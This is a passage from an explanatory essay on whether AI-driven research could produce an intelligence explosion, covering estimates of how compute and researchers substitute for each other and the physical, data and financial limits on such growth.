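The elasticity estimate comes from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more research compute per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58.

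But the leading models also grew, so an experiment at close to full size took more compute each year. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

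The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how compute was divided, from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They assumed the same ratio for every company and every year. This holds the number of full-size experiments constant, which makes the second estimate especially fragile, as they acknowledge. The ratio may also be wrong for 2024 itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an Epoch AI analysis titled *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*. The first estimate is also uncertain, since a different way of calculating the price of compute lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold.

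Much depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from tests at a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many. That would speed up research, but a fixed thousandfold gain doesn't remove the ceiling. To remove it, AI systems would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests. That could be hard, since changes like the move from LSTMs to Transformers help most at full size.

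### What would stop the growth?

If a human-level mind ran on 20 watts, as the brain does, a one-gigawatt data center could run 50 million of them. Today's technology may never reach that efficiency. Ord points out that even the best possible silicon chip could fall well short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network well short of the best possible algorithm. An intelligence explosion could therefore end long before it reached the limits of intelligence.

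Designing smarter systems has its own limits. Collecting new training data may require waiting for events in the world. Ord adds that a system might become so large and complex that each further improvement creates as many problems as it solves. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn new facts, and it could not predict some chaotic systems.

Money could run out sooner. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, but Tadepalli cites an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows only about 1.3-fold a year. Spending has to roughly triple every year to make up the difference. At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion on training this year would have to spend about $276 billion five years from now. Better software can substitute for some of the added compute, though its gains may also depend on larger training runs.

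If the compute required grows exponentially with capability, even a huge increase in effective compute yields a limited number of steps in capability. Suppose better software and more chips could still raise effective compute by a factor of a trillion. If each step takes ten times the compute of the last, that is 12 steps, however long the increase takes. On Epoch AI's index, where ten points take about six times the effective compute, a trillionfold increase would add about 150 points if the relation held that far, compared with the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.
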